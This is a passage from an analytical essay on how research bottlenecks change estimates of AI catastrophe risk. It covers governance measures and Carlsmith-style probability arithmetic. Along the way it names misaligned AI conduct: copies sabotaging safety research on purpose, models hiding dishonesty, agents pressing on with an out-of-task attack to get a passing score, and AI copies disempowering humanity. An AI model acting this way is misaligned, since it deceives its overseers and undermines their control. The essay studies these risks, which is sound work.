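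This is the best reply to the claim that slow progress is safe, but it applies only to some threats. In ten years, people can draft a law, test a safeguard or arrest a criminal, which they would not have time to do in ten weeks. Slow progress has its own dangers, but it gives people many more chances to change direction.

### Does safety research face the same bottlenecks?

The bottlenecks that slow other AI research also slow safety research. Its easy discoveries come first too, and researchers need chips to test a safety method on a leading model. Safety research may therefore make less progress in the extra time than people who find the absence of an explosion reassuring often assume.

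Suppose that at today's pace developers need five years to build human-level AI and safety researchers need ten to learn how to control it. If a bottleneck halves the speed of both, human-level AI takes ten years and the safety work takes twenty. Safety researchers are then halfway done when human-level AI arrives, just as they would have been without the bottleneck. The extra five years help only with things that don't depend on the pace of research, such as passing laws, training inspectors or replacing insecure software.

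A bottleneck is unlikely to slow safety research and capabilities research equally. Safety research may have more easy discoveries left, because far fewer people have worked on it. Jacob Haimes, who hosts the Into AI Safety podcast, estimates that funders spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024, while private investors put about $150 billion into AI. His estimate relies mainly on grant records and leaves out AI companies' own safety spending, but even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap. The effect of a chip shortage is less certain. Safety experiments often need less computing power than training a new model, but a company short of chips may cut those experiments first.

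Automation could favour capabilities research over safety research even more. AI improves fastest at work where a computer can check the results, such as making a program run faster. Much safety research lacks such a check. For example, a method that seems to make a model honest may only have taught it to hide its dishonesty.

Still, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did.

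Deciding which research is worth doing is a different skill, and the evidence about it is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can in some situations outperform experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But the tests that models designed in November were not useful to METR's staff, and designing tests for AI systems is a form of safety work.

These results are too few to settle the matter, but they make it plausible that automated research would at first speed up AI development more than safety work. If so, an intelligence explosion would be particularly bad for safety, and a bottleneck that prevented one would help safety researchers relative to other AI researchers. This argument assumes that the difference in skill will last. If models acquire good judgement before they can do the rest of a researcher's job, automated safety research might keep up, a possibility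 Chan and colleagues also allow for.

A developer with millions of copies of a human-level AI could set many of them to work on safety, provided it could trust what they produced. But misaligned copies might do this work badly on purpose, so people would have to check it, and people can check only so much in a week, however many copies are working. A slow period after human-level AI arrives would therefore be especially valuable, because people could catch up on the checking before anyone built a stronger AI.

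### How people are using the time

Governments can use extra time well only if they know what is happening inside AI companies, which hold most of the evidence about AI research. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will do the same from January 2027, with incidents to be reported within 72 hours. But Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either fail to cover AI that companies use internally for research, or don't specify which figures companies must report. They want standard reports on measures such as how much of the research AI does and how fast its efficiency improves.

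Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its study of the company, and METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but not most of what led to them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, because publishing the information could leave everyone less time to respond. But the redactions also leave lawmakers relying on conclusions they can't examine.

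International agreements have gone less far. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

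Some developers have asked for rules that would create more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a company should wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Lifland and colleagues go much further and want the whole industry to pause until countries reach an agreement. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, one of those colleagues, testified in September to a US Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management.

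A 90-day wait is shorter than the time it now takes for the length of AI tasks measured by METR to double. It would still let inspectors examine a model before it did much research, which is more useful if progress between models is slow. During an explosion, a company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could fall years behind, which would give it a strong reason to break the rule. If bottlenecks slowed progress, companies would lose less ground by following the rule and could agree on it more easily.

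These measures show that governments and companies are using some of the time, mostly to gather information. Few of the measures would yet stop a developer from running millions of copies of a model whose aims nobody understood. Whether they are strengthened in time depends on when human-level AI arrives, which forecasters dispute. It could arrive before the first Illinois audit if Lifland and colleagues are right, or after auditors have had several years of practice if Naam is right.

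## How much does the risk estimate fall without an explosion?

Someone who worries about AI should worry less if they decide that research bottlenecks make an intelligence explosion unlikely. How much less depends mainly on how dangerous they think AI would be without an explosion, and published estimates of that danger are rare.

### The arithmetic

The total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is a weighted average of the risk with an explosion and the risk without one:

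total risk = P(explosion) × risk given an explosion + P(no explosion) × risk given no explosion

The table applies this to two imaginary people, with illustrative figures. Both think an explosion would carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and both cut their probability of an explosion from 50 to 5 percent after reading the critics. They disagree only about the risk without an explosion.

| | Risk given an explosion | Risk given none | Total at first | Total afterwards |
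|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 10% | 25% | 11.5% |
| Second person | 40% | 0.1% | about 20% | about 2% |

The first person's new total is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10, or 11.5 percent. The second person's is 2 + 0.095, or about 2.1 percent. The same objections therefore remove about half of the first person's estimate and nine tenths of the second's. If the first person still puts the risk without an explosion at 10 percent, no further evidence against an explosion can bring the total below 10 percent.

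The figures also depend on what counts as an explosion. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of the sustained acceleration in Thorstad's singularity hypothesis, a 45 percent chance of a burst that packs a decade of progress into a few months and then levels off, and a 50 percent chance of neither. If the risks of catastrophe in these cases are 40, 30 and 5 percent, the total risk is 18 percent. If "explosion" includes the bursts, the risk without an explosion is 5 percent. If it includes only the sustained acceleration, the risk without an explosion is about 17 percent, because the burst cases now count as having no explosion. A critic who has argued only against Thorstad's hypothesis therefore can't use the 5 percent figure.

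### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021, Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise in his version of the argument, for the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
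| Some deployed agents seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent but didn't change the individual figures in the report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that number "much too low".

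Carlsmith asks readers not to treat his numbers as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall risk estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

His 5 percent estimate covers both fast and slow progress, so it isn't an estimate of the risk without an explosion, even though none of his premises mentions one. If he had put the chance of an explosion at 50 percent, the total would be 5 percent whether the risk was 9 percent with an explosion and 1 percent without, or 6 percent with and 4 percent without.

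He clearly thinks slower progress helps, because he says that the step from a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) to total disempowerment is especially uncertain when progress is slower. After a serious incident, people might recall products, pass laws or agree on bans. Nuclear accidents, for example, led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power. But he also expects some corrections to fail, partly because penalising misbehaviour may only teach a system to hide it. He gives climate change as an example of warnings not being enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the world still has not brought emissions under control.

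If slow progress halved Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment, his total would fall to about 2.6 percent. If it also halved his 65 percent for serious damage, the total would be 1.3 percent. Reaching the second imaginary person's 0.1 percent would take a 50-fold reduction from his original total, so that person must disagree with Carlsmith about much more than speed.

### An estimate that relies on slow progress

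Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, came closer to estimating the risk without an explosion in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He gave an "extremely rough" 90 percent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those most concerned about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually. He expected systems to have minor failures before fatal ones, and researchers to fix the causes instead of only treating the symptoms. He pointed out that a great deal of research on fairness followed once people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly. He also expected people to catch AI systems deceiving them in less serious cases first.

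Shah thought slow progress much more likely than fast, but still put the risk at about 10 percent. Some of that presumably came from the chance of fast progress. For example, if he had given fast progress a 10 percent chance and a 50 percent risk, the risk under slow progress would be about 6 percent. His figure covers only extinction, but he also told AI Impacts that people might gradually hand the economy over to AI systems until they had lost control of the future, without any deception.

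In December 2025 Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he still expected people to see problems coming. But he saw some risk that good behaviour in weaker systems would not carry over to systems powerful enough to take control. Slow progress reduces that risk only if tests on weaker systems help predict how stronger ones will behave.

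### From "no explosion" to "low risk"

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the case for existential risk. He argues that nobody has observed one in the sixty years since Good proposed it, that no AI system has kept improving itself without human direction, and that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. He concludes that scholars should give a low probability to "near-term superintelligence-mediated catastrophe".

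The first of this argument's two steps, from "no explosion so far" to "an explosion is unlikely", is weak. Most defenders of the explosion hypothesis expect an explosion only once AI does most AI research, which it did not do in 2025. Both sides would have predicted no explosion by then, so its absence shouldn't change anyone's mind much. The test scores are poor evidence of a slowdown, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 percent. El Louadi himself accepts that the data don't rule out later acceleration.

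The second step, from an unlikely explosion to a low total risk, works only for someone whose estimate resembles the second imaginary person's. El Louadi's stated conclusion is about near-term superintelligence and doesn't address the risk from human-level systems. But he also dismisses the existential-risk debate of 2025 as "speculative ideology", and to justify that he needs a separate argument that AI would be safe without an explosion.

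He gives part of an argument that misalignment is unlikely at any pace of progress. He says that models which flatter their users are too deferential, not hostile, and that the rate of catastrophic failures has fallen by orders of magnitude each year, though he gives no figures. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes this harder to believe, since most of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, so the attack doesn't refute his doubt that models would pursue more ambitious aims.

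### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. Defenders of such a claim therefore have to do more than show that it is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations.

How probable a claim is after new evidence depends on how probable it was before. If the evidence is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises a probability of 1 percent to about 9 percent, but a probability of 0.01 percent to only about 0.1 percent.

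Thorstad applies this standard to the singularity hypothesis because growth that is both so fast and so sustained would be very unusual. The human-level argument doesn't claim such growth, but its conclusion is also extraordinary, because nothing has ever permanently disempowered humanity. Its premise about numbers needs little more than arithmetic, since a company could run millions of copies of the AI on chips it already owns. The claim that those copies could permanently defeat humanity needs much stronger evidence, and the whole argument can't be more probable than that claim.

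It is harder to say how low the starting probability should be. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence, because no earlier threat involved millions of artificial workers as able as people. Carlsmith doubts his own argument partly because it feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he writes that such pictures of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures.

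A very low risk estimate needs evidence too. A risk of 0.1 percent means that if a thousand worlds like ours went through this century without an explosion, 999 would avoid an AI catastrophe. Thorstad's case against rapid growth can't establish that, because it addresses whether an explosion will happen, and this estimate already assumes that none does. Someone could instead reach 0.1 percent by giving misalignment, joint action and sufficiency a 10 percent chance each and granting everything else, though whether those three figures can simply be multiplied is a separate problem.

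### Why the premises move together

Multiplying probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, which Carlsmith warns is hard for people to do. If millions of AI copies turn out to be hostile even though their developers tested them, the tests have failed, so other safeguards that rely on the same methods are more likely to fail too. Someone who forgets this will underestimate the total risk.

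Research bottlenecks connect the premises in a more complicated way, because they affect when human-level AI arrives, how many copies of it can run, and how quickly safety research progresses. If a shortage of good ideas delays human-level AI, the copies will have more chips and automated equipment to use, but people will also have had longer to prepare, even if safety research has been just as slow.

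Suppose, for illustration, that late and early arrival are equally likely:

| | The copies could win | People fail to stop them | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrival | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Early arrival | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 25 percent, but the right answer is 16 percent. A delay would make both premises more likely if companies came to depend on AI faster than anyone built safeguards. If each premise had a probability of 80 percent under late arrival and 20 percent under early arrival, the right answer would be 34 percent. So when the premises depend on each other, the risk can be higher or lower than the product of their averages.

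It also means that the risk without an explosion may change when someone becomes convinced that bottlenecks are strong. The first imaginary person kept it at 10 percent, which gave a new total of 11.5 percent. If strong bottlenecks lowered it to 6 percent, the new total would be 7.7 percent, and if they raised it to 12 percent, the new total would be 13.4 percent.

The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on why there is no explosion. A shortage of chips, unlike a shortage of ideas, limits the number of copies. If governments prevented an explosion by agreeing to slow AI development, the risk would probably be lower, because governments able to enforce that agreement could also restrict how companies used human-level systems.

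### Could the risk be close to certain?

According to El Louadi, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats catastrophe as close to inevitable. The human-level argument gives much less support to estimates that high. If each of its six premises had a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 53 percent chance. For the conclusion to have a 95 percent chance, the premises would have to average about 99 percent each.

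Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely can estimate a very high total risk of catastrophe only if they also think the risk is very high without an explosion. If an explosion has a 5 percent chance and would certainly be fatal, a total risk of 95 percent requires a risk of almost 95 percent without one. Karnofsky's argument that hostile AI copies could win falls well short of supporting that figure, because he assumes that the copies would be hostile and would cooperate, which someone defending a near-certain estimate would have to show.

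A defender of a very high estimate could reply that slow progress only spreads the danger over a longer period, because people have to keep every new generation of models under control for as long as anyone builds them, and hostile AIs need to succeed only once. A 5 percent risk each year adds up to 40 percent over ten years and 92 percent over fifty.

The reply is right that a small yearly risk can add up to a large total, but it assumes that the yearly risk doesn't fall. If people learned from failures and the risk halved every ten years, the total would level off at about 64 percent. If it halved every year, the total would stay below 10 percent. The reply also relies on risk from AI beyond human level. Fifty years of even fairly slow progress could produce superintelligence without an intelligence explosion, and much of the danger would then come from that superintelligence.
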